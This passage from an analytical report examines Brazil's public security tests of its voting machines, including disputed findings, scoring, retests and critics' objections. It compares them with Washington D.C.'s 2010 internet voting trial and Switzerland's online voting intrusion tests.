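Testers following the third plan found a fault in JE-Connect, the kit that election staff use to transmit results. A certain sequence of ordinary actions made the program unusable until someone restarted it. The evaluators did not consider this a security vulnerability in the classic sense, and found that it had no effect on votes. They sent the fault to the Confirmation Test because anyone could reproduce it and it might interrupt the service.

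In the remaining plan, the participant identified three outdated software components in the same kit, all with publicly known weaknesses. The participant had checked the documentation but not attacked anything. The evaluators saw no need for a retest, because the TSE's engineers had already identified, corrected and documented the problem.

All of these weaknesses were in the programs that prepare the voting machines beforehand or transfer the results afterward, not in the machines themselves. The evaluating committee concluded that the results did not compromise the integrity of the election, the secrecy of the vote or the outcome. Its account of the findings supports that conclusion for the attacks that were tried. The committee also treats the many questions from participants as confirmation that the system is secure and mature. This is less convincing, because a large number of questions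 may show that a system is complicated or poorly documented, but does not show that it is secure.

The findings also came from very few people. One group of three produced two of the plans that went to the Confirmation Test, and one individual produced the third. The TSE's list of approved plans shows that the regulating committee had approved both of the group's successful plans only "with reservations". If the committee had refused them, the record would have shown one finding rather than three, though the system would have been no safer.

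### A real flaw or a point for improvement?

The two committees disagreed openly about the incomplete file check. The evaluating committee called it a real security flaw that the participant had identified but not effectively exploited, though it acknowledged that an attacker would first have to get through earlier layers of security. The TSE's regulating committee agreed that the check needed improvement but denied that it was a real flaw in this setting. It pointed out that the earlier layers had stopped every malicious file during the test, that the system verifies digital signatures at several points, and that the receiving program accepts files only from an authenticated sender.

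Part of the dispute is about what to call the weakness. Under the call's definitions, it was probably not a failure, since nobody saw the system violate its specification. But it fits the definition of a vulnerability fairly well. That definition covers a weakness in one barrier even when it is not enough to affect a vote, so the weakness can qualify even if other barriers exist. On this point the evaluators were closer to the rules than the court's staff were. The regulating committee's argument is about how much harm the weakness could do, which is a separate question, and there it has a reasonable case.

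The evaluators and the regulating committee also disagreed about how to check the repair. The evaluators wanted the participant to come back, and told the TSE to provide conditions that would allow a proper test of the correction. The committee replied that the earlier barriers should not be removed, because the software would then behave differently from the real system. It considered reading the corrected code sufficient.

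Both positions have some merit. A test on a stripped-down system can exaggerate a danger. But the attack had failed in December, before anyone repaired the check, so repeating it in May with every barrier in place would presumably fail whether or not the repair worked. Reading the code, which is how the participant had found the weakness, would be more informative. The engineers could also have run the corrected check by itself on a separate computer, with a range of malicious files, and left the election software untouched. This would have given the evaluators a practical test without the distortion that worried the regulating committee.

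The disagreement reflects well on the process in one respect, because a committee with eight outside members contradicted the court's staff and the rules required the court to publish both reports together. Evaluators who could not contradict the organizer would fail O'Neill's condition for a useful audit. But the evaluators' power was limited. The regulating committee used its own report to dispute their ruling and argue for a weaker retest.

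### Six plans with two different outcomes

The committees' reports also differ on how many attacks took place. According to the regulating committee, participants carried out 29 of the 38 approved plans. They chose not to carry out six others, and the remaining three belonged to people who did not attend. The TSE's evaluating committee counts only the absentees' three plans as not carried out. It lists the other six among the plans that participants carried out without finding anything.

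The two reports number the plans differently, so a reader can see the discrepancy only by matching the plans' titles. Four of the six plans covered the security module that protects the machine's cryptographic keys, the terminal that election officials use, possible memory errors in the voting software, and a possible gap between when the system checks a file and when it uses it. The other two aimed to discover how people had voted, one from the sound of the keypad and the other by copying the picture on the screen.

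A counting error probably explains the difference. The regulating committee's summary table gives a total of 35 plans carried out during the week, but divides them into 19 completed, ten partly completed and six not attempted. Participants also filed 35 closing reports, and the evaluators may have counted every plan with a closing report as carried out. Neither committee gives this explanation. The evaluators also write that every plan that produced no findings was carried out as intended, which does not fit the ten partial tests.

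The error matters most for the secrecy of the vote. Seven of the 38 approved plans mainly targeted secrecy, and according to the regulating committee, participants carried out only four of those seven. The keypad plan was supposed to build on a finding from an earlier edition, so it would have helped show whether that problem persists. Someone who relied on the evaluators' report would believe that the attack had failed, when nobody had tried it.

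### The retests of 2022 and 2024

In November 2021, Luís Roberto Barroso, then president of the TSE, announced five findings from that year's test. *TSE Releases Electronic Voting Machine Security Test Results* (Richter, 2021) reports that Barroso considered none of them truly serious because none could affect the outcome of an election. He added that nobody had successfully attacked the software that runs the machine or the application that stores the names of voters and candidates.

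The retest began on 11 May 2022. Crusoé's *Teste com hackers não encontrou falha nas urnas, diz TSE* reports that groups including Federal Police experts carried out five attack plans. Sandro Vieira, a judge in the office of the TSE's president, announced that none of them had changed a vote or interfered with the totals, and that the court had resolved the problems from the first phase. The lack of changed votes could not show that the repairs had worked, because by the court's own account the attacks of November 2021 had not changed a vote either. Evidence for the repairs would have to come from the details of each repeated attack and from the statements that participants signed.

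The final report reached the court's next president, Edson Fachin, on 30 May 2022, more than four months before the election. Besides covering repairs, it recommended that the court publicize the totals printed by each machine more widely and hold events such as hackathons to look for further weaknesses, according to vLex's *Relatório final após testes de segurança sugere mais publicidade aos boletins*. Publicizing the totals would help voters check part of the count themselves, which attack tests cannot do.

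The 2023 edition followed a similar calendar, with participants attacking the system from 27 November to 2 December and the Confirmation Test running from 15 to 17 May 2024, before that October's municipal elections. Itabira Online reported that teams from the Federal Police and the Federal University of Mato Grosso do Sul returned to check whether the TSE had corrected the faults from the year before. Marcos Simplicio, a University of São Paulo professor who works with the group supporting the tests, explained the procedure in Jornal da USP's *Segunda fase de testes das urnas eletrônicas reforça segurança do sistema* (2024).

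The TSE's final report on the 2023 edition summarizes the changes its engineers made after the attack week. This is more useful than a general assurance because a reader can compare each change with the finding that prompted it. In both cycles, the retest took place about five months before the vote. This left time for further work if a repair failed, but also for new software changes that the returning participants would never see.

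Federal Police employees took part in both retests. They have expertise, and the Federal Police does not answer to the TSE. But they are public officials testing a public system, so a citizen who distrusts the state in general may not find them much more convincing than the court's own engineers. This makes the university team a useful addition.

### The Confirmation Test of May 2026

A limited search found no announced results from the latest retest, scheduled for 13–15 May 2026. It also found neither of the final reports due in June, nor the compendium due in July. The search may have missed them, or the TSE may have changed the dates, which the call allows its president to do.

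Nunes Marques took office as president of the TSE on the evening of 12 May, the day before the retest was due to begin. On 18 May, three days after the retest's scheduled end, he signed an order changing the membership of all four committees. The order named a judge to chair the evaluating committee in place of the one who had represented the court there in December, when the evaluators asked for a proper retest of the file check. The earlier judge was therefore no longer on the committee when it had to decide whether the court had provided one. Replacing staff after a change of president is routine, and most of the outside evaluators may have stayed.

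The retest received little public attention at the time. In an article about the new president's inauguration, Correio da Manhã (2026) quoted the vice-president of Abrig, an association of government-relations professionals, as saying that all tests of the machines for 2026 had taken place the year before. The vice-president mentioned the opening of the source code and the December attack week, but not the Confirmation Test, which was due to start the week the article appeared.

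The December reports show that outsiders found several weaknesses and that the court promised to repair them. The missing results are needed to judge whether the repairs worked. They would need to include the names of the participants who returned and any objections they submitted, because under the call's rules a finding counts as fixed if its finder does not attend.

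## What participants and outside scholars say about the Brazilian tests

When the TSE presents test results, it usually stresses that no participant could have changed an election's outcome. Participants also ask whether they could see how people had voted or run their own software on a machine. The two sides disagreed most sharply over the 2012 and 2017 tests, which the computer scientist Diego Aranha entered with two different teams.

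### Recovering the votes in 2012

Nine teams with 24 members in total took part in the second Public Security Test, in March 2012. Unlike the participants in 2009, they could read the source code of the voting software. Aranha and colleagues, then at the University of Brasília, submitted one plan to break the secrecy of the vote and another to corrupt the results. They had time to carry out only the first.

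For these trials, the TSE drew up a secret list of invented votes. Part of the team cast the votes in order on a voting machine while officials watched. The other members, who had no contact with them, then tried to reconstruct the list from the files the machine writes after voting closes. They succeeded completely in simulated elections with 10, 16, 21 and 475 voters. The TSE had asked for the 475-voter trial, in which 82% of the test's 580 fictional voters took part, the same turnout as in the previous election.

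The team did not tamper with the machine's software or hardware, and it analysed only files that become public after a real election, so the attack would have left no trace. The team recovered the order of the votes, but the files did not contain voters' names. To learn how a particular person had voted, an attacker would also have needed to know when that person voted or their place in the queue.

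The TSE called the result a valuable contribution but denied that anyone could link a vote to a person. *Security and Threats in the Brazilian e-Voting System* (Pegorini, Souza and colleagues, 2021) summarizes its reasons: the team had read the source code, which would not happen in a real election; voters arrive in no set order; and the polling station's list of voters is alphabetical. These reasons fairly describe the limits of what can be learned from the public files alone. But the team's main worry was voter coercion, which has been common enough in Brazil to have its own name, *voto de cabresto*. The TSE's reasons do less to answer that worry, because someone who threatens voters may also be able to watch the queue.

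### A score of 0.0313 out of 400

In the 2012 test, the TSE ranked competing teams with a points formula. Attacks scored higher if they were more serious or had a wider reach, and lower if they were slow or had many intervention points, meaning things an attacker had to reach or get past. Proposing a suitable repair doubled the total.

| Input | Possible values | Evaluators' decision | Team's objection |
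|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the first relevant result | 1 to 15 | 4, for 176 minutes | None to the value itself, but rewarding speed favours easy attacks over dangerous ones |
| Intervention points | The number counted | 4: the machine, its seal, the memory cards and the source code | The simulation required them, but a real attack would not |
| Type of attack | 1 for a failure, 10 for a fraud | 1 | The machine never failed, and the plan was to break anonymity |
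| Geographic reach | 1 for a polling place, up to 20 for the whole country | 1 | None specific |

Aranha and colleagues objected in most detail to the intervention points. They argued that nobody can simulate an election without touching a voting machine. The team had to break a seal to get the files, but political parties receive the same files after a real election. They thought it made even less sense to penalize access to the source code, since the event was meant to evaluate the protections written into that code.

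The team also could not understand why the evaluators had classified the attack as a failure rather than a fraud. Under the rules, a failure leaves the anonymity of the votes intact, and the machine had shown no malfunction. The evaluators published the intervention points and the scores without explaining their decisions. They may have shared the TSE's view that votes without names are still anonymous, which would explain the classification.

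The values show roughly how much each decision lowered the team's score. The maximum of 400 equals 10 × 20 × 2, which suggests that the formula multiplied the values for the type of attack and its reach. If the team received the bonus for proposing a repair, the limited reach divided the maximum by 20, the "failure" label divided it by 10, and time and intervention points together divided it by 64. The result is 0.03125, which rounds to the team's score. Labeling the attack a fraud would have raised the score only to about 0.31.

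The team thought its score meant that the evaluators had either not understood how serious the weakness was or deliberately played it down. The scoring formula was probably also a cause, because any attack that took about three hours, involved four intervention points and affected one polling place at a time would have scored below 1, however serious the weakness it exposed. The team still won the competition, so the other teams must have scored even lower.

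According to Pegorini and colleagues, the TSE held no test in 2014 so it could review how it evaluated participants' work. It later stopped relying on a single number. The TSE's *Relatório Final da Comissão Avaliadora* on the 2019 test describes each result by its intervention points, effect on security, geographic extent and context, and classifies the plans by whether they helped improve the system. The evaluators had used the same criteria in 2017. The call for the 2025 test contains no points formula.

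### Running unauthorized software in 2017

Aranha returned in 2017 with four new teammates from three other universities and a company. In *Execução de código arbitrário na urna eletrônica brasileira*, Aranha, Barbosa and colleagues (2018) report that the voting machine's software had grown to 24 million lines of code. The TSE approved all four of the team's original plans, and the team added a fifth during the event.

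The team read the protected contents of the memory cards that officials use to install the software, and then ran its own code on a voting machine. It changed the text on the voter's screen to promote a fictional candidate. It also altered the machine's event log and showed that a dishonest poll worker could discover how particular people had voted.

The team then tried to interfere with the votes themselves. It stopped the machine from storing them, but a defence in the software detected that the ballot was empty and reported an error. The team prepared another version that would change votes instead of discarding them. But each trial on a real machine took 30 to 40 minutes, and the organizers ended the session at 6 p.m. on the last day, before the team could test the new version.

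The most important question of the event was whether the vote-changing attack would have succeeded. Nobody knows, although one more hour could have settled it. The team's control over the software makes success plausible, but a consistency check had caught the simpler version and might have caught this one too.

The team also dropped a plan to check whether the TSE had fixed the secrecy flaw from 2012, because it ran out of time. The team had read the relevant code and considered it significantly better than before, though perhaps still not good enough.

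The TSE had removed the encryption keys from the source code it showed to participants, but its staff overlooked one, and Aranha's team used it. The mistake saved the team time, but the weakness did not depend on it, since a group of Federal Police experts obtained the same key on the last day without relying on the source code.

### How serious the 2017 flaws were

While the event was still under way, TSE official Melo Cruz told reporters that hackers could not "alter or identify the vote". According to O Popular (2017), the official added that the machines have no network connection, so an attacker would need physical access to one, and that this was implausible given the constant surveillance during voting.

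The claim about altering votes was correct, since nobody had altered one. The claim about identifying votes conflicts with the team's account of revealing particular voters' choices in a simulated election. Surveillance on election day also doesn't fully address the concern about physical access. Officials install the software some days before the vote, and one memory card can serve up to 50 machines, according to the TSE. An attacker who reached a card before election day might not need to touch any machine during the voting.

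The results also refuted some of the TSE's earlier public claims. In a 2014 FAQ, the court said that nobody could run unauthorized programs on the machine and that it was "not vulnerable to external attacks". Aranha and colleagues ran an unauthorized program by a route they believed was open to an outsider who obtained an installation card. The court therefore has good reason to word its claims more carefully.

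In its 2018 report on the repairs, the TSE attributed the flaw to two mistakes. Its staff had not automated the list of files that needed a digital signature, so two files lacked one. A second check should have detected any change to these files, but both the check and the program that tested it contained an error. The engineers corrected the check, automated the signing and removed the encryption keys from the source code.

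After the Confirmation Test, Aranha accepted in *(In)segurança da urna eletrônica brasileira* that the installation procedure had become more robust, but considered the system still vulnerable to insiders. One obstacle to a deeper repair was that the 2007 model lacked the security chip that could have protected the keys on newer machines. The TSE avoided running two versions of the software because it wanted any machine to be able to replace any other on election day. According to the team, the oldest model in use therefore set the level of security for all the others.

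### Whether flaws returned

Flaws that recur across editions would suggest that the tests lead the TSE to fix individual problems without changing how it writes its software. Pegorini and colleagues looked for recurring flaws in the TSE's published reports on the first five editions. They labelled passages, compared the labels within and between editions, and sorted them into flaws, repairs, successful attacks and unsuccessful attacks. They didn't test any machines themselves, so their study depends on the TSE's reports being accurate and complete.

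| Edition | Main findings | The TSE's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A participant picked up signals from the keypad, but only from five centimetres away | Keypads on later machines encrypt their signals |
| 2012 | A team recovered the votes in the order people cast them | A better way of shuffling the stored votes |
| 2016 | One participant produced false totals that the system accepted, and a group recorded votes through the audio feature for blind voters | A stronger check on the totals, limits on the audio feature and an on-screen warning when it is active |
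| 2017 | Participants obtained an encryption key and ran unauthorized code | Corrected signature checks and fewer keys in the code |
| 2019 | A group obtained another encryption key and altered data on the machine's printed reports | Keys removed from a further program and more use of signed data |

The 2009 repair appears to have worked. In 2019, participants tried again to read the keypad's electrical signals and failed because the TSE had shielded the keyboards, according to The Rio Times. But in the 2021 edition, a participant used another method, building a device that recorded every key a voter pressed. The evaluators considered it very well made and hard to notice. The TSE's *Relatório da Comissão Avaliadora* lists a review of poll workers' training among the responses, since workers who know what to look for may spot such a device.

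Weak protection of encryption keys persisted for longer. Aranha's first team warned about it in 2012, and his second team exploited it in 2017. In a later paper, *The return of software vulnerabilities in the Brazilian voting machine*, the second team traced the 2017 flaws back to the earlier analysis. After the 2017 test, the TSE removed keys from the voting machine's core software. Two years later, Federal Police experts found a key in the program that protects the computers used to prepare elections. Each repair fixed the place where participants had found a key but left a similar weakness elsewhere.

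*Teste Público de Segurança 2023* (2026), the TSE's compendium on the test two editions later, suggests that this pattern continued. Participants reported seven supposed findings, and the evaluators sent five of them to the court's engineers as possible improvements. Two came from Federal Police plans to extract encryption keys, and a third from a plan to run unauthorized code on the 2020 model of the machine. The other two came from a university team and concerned the security program on the preparation computers and the JE-Connect transmission kit. In 2025, participants again reported weaknesses in both components.

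The titles of plans can exaggerate what participants achieved, and two weaknesses in the same component may be unrelated. Participants also tend to return to parts of the system they already know. Even so, the TSE could learn more by searching all its software for the type of error participants have found than by closing one attack route at a time. It did part of this broader search when it automated the signing of files.

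Pegorini and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that outsiders cannot easily confirm the repairs described in the TSE's reports, because the source code is not public. The Confirmation Test only partly makes up for this.

A dissertation by Santos gives a more favourable picture of the TSE's record. Santos collected 27 reports on Brazil's elections from official overseers, the federal audit court, election observers and participants in the Public Security Test. The TSE had fully or partly followed 71% of the recommendations made up to the 2022 election and, by February 2024, 61% of those made afterwards, which it had had less time to act on. Some of these recommendations are unrelated to the tests, but the percentages suggest that the TSE acts at least partly on most of the criticism it receives.

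### Approval of plans

Participants and scholars have objected to the conditions of the tests and to the TSE's reading of the results. One objection is that participants must reveal their attacks beforehand. Pegorini and colleagues worry that the TSE could use the plans to add barriers before the event, making the system look safer than it is. According to Itabira Online, the TSE's technology secretary defended the requirement by saying that the court can reproduce a test later only if the participant has defined it in advance. This is a sensible reason to require a written plan, but it does not explain why the court's staff should be able to reject one.

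The 2025 rules largely address the worry about added barriers. The TSE sealed the software before participants submitted their plans. Its call allowed participants to add their own digital signatures to the code at the sealing ceremony and to use verification programs during the attack week to check that the machines were running the sealed version. A late change to the software would therefore have been hard to hide.

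The TSE's power to reject plans is a more serious problem. In 2023, participants submitted 48 plans before the event, and the committee approved 34 of them (71%) after appeals. By 2025, submissions had more than doubled but approvals had hardly grown, so the approval rate was about half what it was in 2023.

The new plans may have been worse on average, since many more people had registered. The committee may also have had only enough staff and machines for about the same number of attacks, although the call does not list lack of capacity as a reason to reject a plan. When too many entries qualified in 2025, the court's president admitted 17, two more than the limit, instead of holding a draw, according to the TSE's *Lista final das inscrições selecionadas e os respectivos planos de teste aprovados* (2025). This was generous, but it helped only those whose plans had already passed.

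The TSE has also published more about approved plans than about rejected ones. The 2023 compendium contains about 160 pages of approved plans but only two pages on the committee's analysis of the submitted plans. In 2025, the TSE gave its reasons for dismissing appeals in the test's online system, not in the public list. The 2017 team had no trouble getting approval, so the approval rule does not always keep out serious attacks.

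### Shortage of time

Aranha's 2012 team spent only five hours reading source code. It had to share four computers with the other teams, and one of those teams had the room to itself on the first day. Aranha and colleagues later wrote that the event could detect only easily exploitable weaknesses and that they could not say it significantly improved the system's security. Aranha's 2017 team called the tests the best opportunity for independent experts to evaluate the system, but it still asked for more time and pointed out that people planning a real fraud would work under very different conditions.

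The TSE has since relaxed the rules. The 2025 call gave participants several days to read the code and let them consult it again during the attack week. The evaluating committee, not the court's technical staff, decided on requests for an extra day. This option is a real concession, because the TSE extended the event in 2023 when two groups asked.

However, participants have to request the extra day at least 24 hours before the final date. Someone who makes a breakthrough on the last afternoon, as Aranha's team nearly did in 2017, would be too late to ask. Letting the evaluators extend the time for any attack still in progress would deal with such cases better.

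The maximum group size also fell, from five people in 2017 to three in 2025. Aranha recalls that each of the five people on the 2017 team contributed an essential idea at some point. Under the 2025 limit, that team would have had to leave two people out or split into separate entries, so the additional time did not necessarily give participants more capacity to find complicated flaws.

### Tools, source code and removed barriers

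In 2016, the TSE made participants sign a confidentiality agreement. It relaxed the agreement the following year after strong pressure from technical experts, so more of them could take part. But the 2017 team could not install its own software on the computers used for reading the code and had only basic programs for searching and viewing text. Aranha also complained that the test involved eight types of form.

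Pegorini and colleagues had criticized an earlier ban on taking notes. The 2025 rules partly met this objection by allowing notes inside the test environment, but they still limited how participants could read the code.

The TSE replies more broadly that participants have advantages a real attacker would lack. The Rio Times reported that after the 2019 test Giuseppe Janino, then the TSE's technology secretary, compared the machine's defences to 30 digital walls and said "the TSE removes these barriers for the test". Janino acknowledged that participants had found weaknesses but saw no risk in them.

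This help makes the test more informative, but the TSE has also used it to discount what participants find. In 2012, it gave them access to the source code, and the evaluators then penalized them for that access. The court also cited the access when it explained why the attack would not work in a real election. This is sometimes fair, since a weakness behind several strong barriers is less urgent than an exposed one. The reports should therefore state which barriers the organizers removed for each attack and whether anyone has shown that the remaining ones would stop it. In 2017, the Federal Police experts reached the same key without the source code, which showed that withholding the code would not have protected the key.

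Janino's description no longer fits the rules very well. The 2025 call provided for a configuration similar to that of the 2026 election, and participants had to justify any request to change it. The regulating committee later objected to removing earlier barriers for the retest of the incomplete file check.

### Components outside the scope

The tests have left out some of the most important parts of the election. In 2012, Aranha and colleagues criticized the exclusion of the central system that adds up the national result. The TSE replied that anyone can add up the published totals from each machine, so an attack on the central system could delay the official result but not change it. The team accepted that people could detect a false total this way, but feared that a successful attack would still damage confidence in the electoral authority.

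The TSE's argument is stronger for the national count than for the voting machine itself. Outsiders can independently check the national sum using the totals printed at each polling station, but voters have no independent record of their individual votes. Still, a false national result could cause turmoil for hours or days before everyone agreed on the correct one.

The scope of the tests has widened. The TSE added the program that prepares the memory cards and part of the transmission system in 2016, and the security chip's software in 2017. By 2025, the tests also covered programs that support audits of the machines, but they still excluded the central totals and fingerprint identification.

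### Insiders and the court's several roles

Aranha's main criticism in both 2012 and 2017 was that the TSE designs its defences against outsiders, although insiders are more dangerous. The developers who write the code could easily obtain the key that the 2017 team had to search for. Pegorini and colleagues likewise concluded that the tests can make the system more resistant to external attackers but may leave it vulnerable to an insider with privileged access.

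The TSE's general answer is that nobody can alter the software after the sealing ceremony. This does not address the risk that a developer inserts harmful code beforehand, because the digital signatures only show that the software has not changed since it was sealed.

In 2018, Aranha listed "completely ignored" insider attacks among the system's persistent problems. That description is now out of date. Besides the plans that imitated a support administrator and a knowledgeable developer, the committee approved one in 2025 about misusing login details or signing keys to insert data into a machine, according to the TSE's *Lista das inscrições selecionadas e dos planos aprovados pela Comissão Reguladora* (2025). That plan led to no findings. Under the call, the court's private keys and passwords stayed secret, so it is unclear how closely the participants could imitate someone who held them.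 Developers who tamper with the source code remain out of scope.

Critics also object that the court tests its own work. Aranha told a cryptography conference in 2016 that a single body controls, runs and judges Brazil's elections, and later said the tests have an intrinsic conflict of interest. The TSE can reply that most of the evaluators come from other institutions, and their dispute with its staff in December 2025 shows that they do not simply repeat the court's views.

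This reply does not apply to the regulating committee. In 2023, 11 of its 12 members came from the TSE's technology department, including the department's head, who led the committee. According to the TSE, the committee also defines the methods and criteria for judging the results, which the evaluators then validate. The department that builds the system therefore helps set the standards for judging attacks on it.

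The evaluators have not changed much either. Three of the academics who signed the 2012 scores, Mamede Lima-Marques, Osvaldo Imamura and Jamil Barbar, were on the evaluating committee again in 2019 and 2023. They know the system well by now, which helps them judge difficult technical claims. But participants who thought the 2012 scoring unfair would have faced some of the same judges more than a decade later. The TSE could keep this experience and still reassure critics by setting fixed terms and letting a body such as the Brazilian Computer Society choose some of the academics.

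### The machine that missed the 2021 test

The TSE introduced a new voting machine, the UE2020, for the October 2022 general election, but participants in the November 2021 test had no chance to attack it. The armed forces' representative on the TSE's Election Transparency Commission raised the omission, and the TSE (2022) addressed it in its technical replies. The new machines arrived only after December 2021, when the test schedule was already under way, according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil universities attest to safety of new voting machines* (2022).

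Three universities reviewed the new model's source code instead. The University of São Paulo concluded that the encryption and digital signatures were safe and that the stored votes remained secret. The Federal University of Pernambuco found no flaws that needed correcting, and the State University of Campinas found no errors that could endanger the machine's integrity or reliability. In August 2022, less than six weeks before the election, the TSE announced that the three had been "unanimous and categorical" in confirming that the system was safe and open to audit.

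The reviews were much better than no outside examination. Aranha worked at Campinas at the time of the 2017 test, and it is hard to dismiss all three institutions as extensions of the court. But a code review checks different things from an attack test. Reviewers may confirm that a program uses sound encryption and still miss a weakness that appears only when someone combines several parts of a working machine. In 2017, Aranha's team found the unsigned files only after it went from reading the source code to examining an actual installation card.

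Participants could not attack the UE2020 until the 2023 test, after Brazilians had already used it to elect a president. That test also included the newer UE2022. Two of the Federal Police findings that the evaluators forwarded to the TSE came from plans aimed at the UE2020, one to extract an encryption key and the other to run unauthorized code. These findings do not prove that the universities made a mistake when they examined the software, because it may have changed since then and the evaluators described the findings only as possible points for improvement.

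## Other governments that invited attacks: Washington, Switzerland and the Pentagon

Participants in Brazil work on the TSE's premises and need approval for every attack. Washington, D.C., Switzerland and the US Department of Defense let people attack over the internet without submitting a plan first. Washington and Switzerland invited attacks on online voting systems, while the Pentagon began with ordinary public websites.

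### Washington, D.C., 2010

In 2010, the District of Columbia's Board of Elections and Ethics planned to let overseas voters return ballots through a website in that November's election. It published the software's source code, set up a mock election, and invited anyone to try to break in. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes what happened when four researchers from the University of Michigan took part.

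The team gained almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours of the system going live. It replaced every vote already cast, set the server to replace later votes too, and discovered how nearly everyone had voted. The main flaw was a small mistake in one line of code, which the team found after a few hours of reading.

The team also found problems that the Board had not meant to test for. A file left on the server contained the login details that real voters would need in November, and there was no time to mail new ones. The team also got into network equipment that officials later described as outside the trial, but the city intended to use it for real election traffic, and a real attacker would not have respected the trial's limits.

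To see whether officials would notice the break-in, the team made the website play the University of Michigan's fight song after each vote. Officials took the servers down about 36 hours later, after learning of the attack from a mailing list where someone had asked what tune played after people voted. Their intrusion detection system had recorded nothing. The trial therefore tested both the software and the staff's ability to notice an attack. That ability is hard to test when supervisors watch the participants, as in Brazil.

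The Board stopped the test five days early, citing "usability issues", and dropped the online return of ballots for November. Overseas voters could still download a blank ballot and post it back. The Board's first explanation was not very candid, but officials later discussed the attack with the team and confirmed that they had not noticed it. The Board blamed the flaw on a new release of an outside component, while the team thought the Board's own adaptation of that component had caused it.

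Wolchok and colleagues praise the Board for holding the trial but criticize how it was run. The Board announced the final start date only three days ahead and left testers unsure of their legal protection. It also planned to end the test three days before real voters could use the system, which was too late to deal properly with a complicated finding. The server's logs showed only a handful of simple attempts by other testers. If the Michigan team had been busy that week, the Board might well have found no serious problems and opened a system that outsiders could take over.

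### Switzerland's attack test in 2019

Swiss cantons had run online voting trials since 2004. Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, wanted approval for a new system that any voter in a participating canton could use. The federal government and the cantons had decided in 2017 to put such systems through a public intrusion test, the Swiss name for a public attack exercise. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019) reports on the first such test, which ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019.

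The test attracted 3,186 registrations from 137 countries. Only 1,090 people or teams logged in to the test platform, and 822 people obtained the voting cards they needed to cast test votes. The organizers received 173 reports from 80 people and accepted 16, all concerning departures from good security practice, the lowest level of severity. Nobody broke into the system, changed a vote or discovered how someone had voted. Together, participants earned CHF 2,000 of the CHF 150,000 available.

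Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) said that around 3,200 international IT experts had attacked the system. But about two-thirds of those registered never logged in, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery assumed that some participants were interested citizens. As in Brazil, the number of registrations overstated how much scrutiny the system received.

The Swiss authorities separated the judging from the system's owner more than Brazil does. They hired a security company, SCRT, to register participants and evaluate their reports, and a committee of federal and cantonal officials oversaw the work. SCRT, Swiss Post and the committee did not disagree about any report, but the cases may have been easy, because none of the accepted findings was serious enough to embarrass anyone.

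The rules also gave participants clearer protection than Washington had. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Öffentlicher Intrusionstest* (2019), a fact sheet issued on the first day, Swiss Post's consent protected them from prosecution for permitted attacks. They could also publish what they learned, after any waiting period that Swiss Post set. The Chancellery acknowledged that the test could not prove the system secure.

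Participants could attack only Swiss Post's voting infrastructure. The rules excluded voters' devices, the cantons' systems, the printers that produced the voting papers, attempts to overload the system, and attempts to deceive voters or staff. The authorities had a reason for each exclusion. For example, staff who knew about the test would be unusually alert to deception, so trying to fool them would reveal little about an ordinary election. Critics still objected to the narrow scope, and the Chancellery's final report recommended learning from their objections.

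### Flaws in the Swiss source code

Swiss Post had published the system's source code on 7 February, as federal rules required. In this system, several servers shuffle the encrypted votes in turn so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server must also produce a mathematical proof that it has not changed any votes. On 12 March, while the test was still under way, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) reported in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that a dishonest operator of one of these servers could have altered votes and still produced a proof that passed the official check.

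The software's supplier, Scytl, had a formal proof that the system was secure. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error, but it depended on the shuffling component being sound, and the code did not meet that condition. Herley describes this limit of mathematical proofs. Lewis and colleagues found nothing to suggest that anyone had introduced the flaw deliberately.

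Researchers then found more flaws. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes several independent ways to produce false evidence of a correct result. One weakness also existed in the older system that four cantons had used since 2016. By the end of the attack test, Swiss Post had received 84 reports about the source code and accepted 28, three of them critical. The company ruled out past manipulation, reasoning that exploiting the flaw in the older system would have produced invalid votes that officials would have noticed when they decrypted the ballot box.

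Swiss Post had to publish the code partly so that participants could prepare, but the Swiss Federal Chancellery ruled the three flaws out of scope because nobody had demonstrated them by attacking the system under test. The official result was therefore no critical findings, although the system had three critical flaws.

The researchers had not enrolled in the test either. Swiss Post's conditions for access to the code included a ban on publishing a flaw until 45 days after the last communication about it. Haines and colleagues rejected these conditions and worked from a copy circulating online. Federal rules already gave everyone the right to examine the code and publish studies of it. After critics accused Swiss Post of restricting that right, the Chancellery told the company to review its terms.

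Participants probably would not have found the shuffling flaw by attacking the servers from outside, because they would first have had to take control of one. An insider might already have that control, so reading the code was a way to look for insider attacks that the test could not simulate.

### What the Swiss authorities did next

Swiss Post announced in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that Scytl had already corrected the first flaw. When the system in use turned out to have a flaw too, Swiss Post withheld the system from the vote of 19 May 2019. The Swiss Federal Chancellery then commissioned three outside reviews, according to its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*.

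Swiss Post and the canton of Geneva, which had already decided to give up its own system, both withdrew their systems in mid-2019, leaving the country without online voting. On 26 June, the national government decided not to make online voting a standard way to vote for the time being and ordered a redesign of the trials, the Swiss Federal Chancellery reports.

Publishing the code also helped voters in Australia. Another Scytl system, in use for a state election in New South Wales, had one of the same flaws, and its code was not open to public review at the time. Haines and colleagues think the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed throughout that election if Switzerland had not required openness.

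In its final report, the Swiss Federal Chancellery called the source-code reports the most valuable and recommended considering rewards for such work. It also suspected that publicity about the attack test had encouraged more people to read the code. The test may therefore have helped people find flaws that its rules excluded.

### The redesigned Swiss system

The government adopted much of this advice. The Swiss Federal Council's *Redesign of e-voting trials* describes the government's 2021 draft rules, which provided for public source code, published audit reports, and bug bounties with a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who follow the rules. The government would also have independent experts check the system. According to Swiss Post's *Publications and source code*, the company published the new system in 2021 and opened a bug bounty with no end date. Researchers who find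 a flaw by reading the code therefore no longer depend on a four-week event.

The law also requires repeated attack tests. The table gives the available results, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Test | Participation | Reports | Confirmed | Highest severity | Paid (CHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, old design | 3,186 registrations | 173 | 16 | Best practice | 2,000 |
| 2022 | About 3,400 people | 2 | 1 | Low | 500 |
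| 2023 | — | — | — | — | — |
| 2024 | 6,923 IP addresses | 4 | 1 | Low | 4,500 |
| 2025 | 2,600 IP addresses | — | — | — | — |
| 2026 | 5,479 IP addresses | 85 | 6 | High | About 38,000 |

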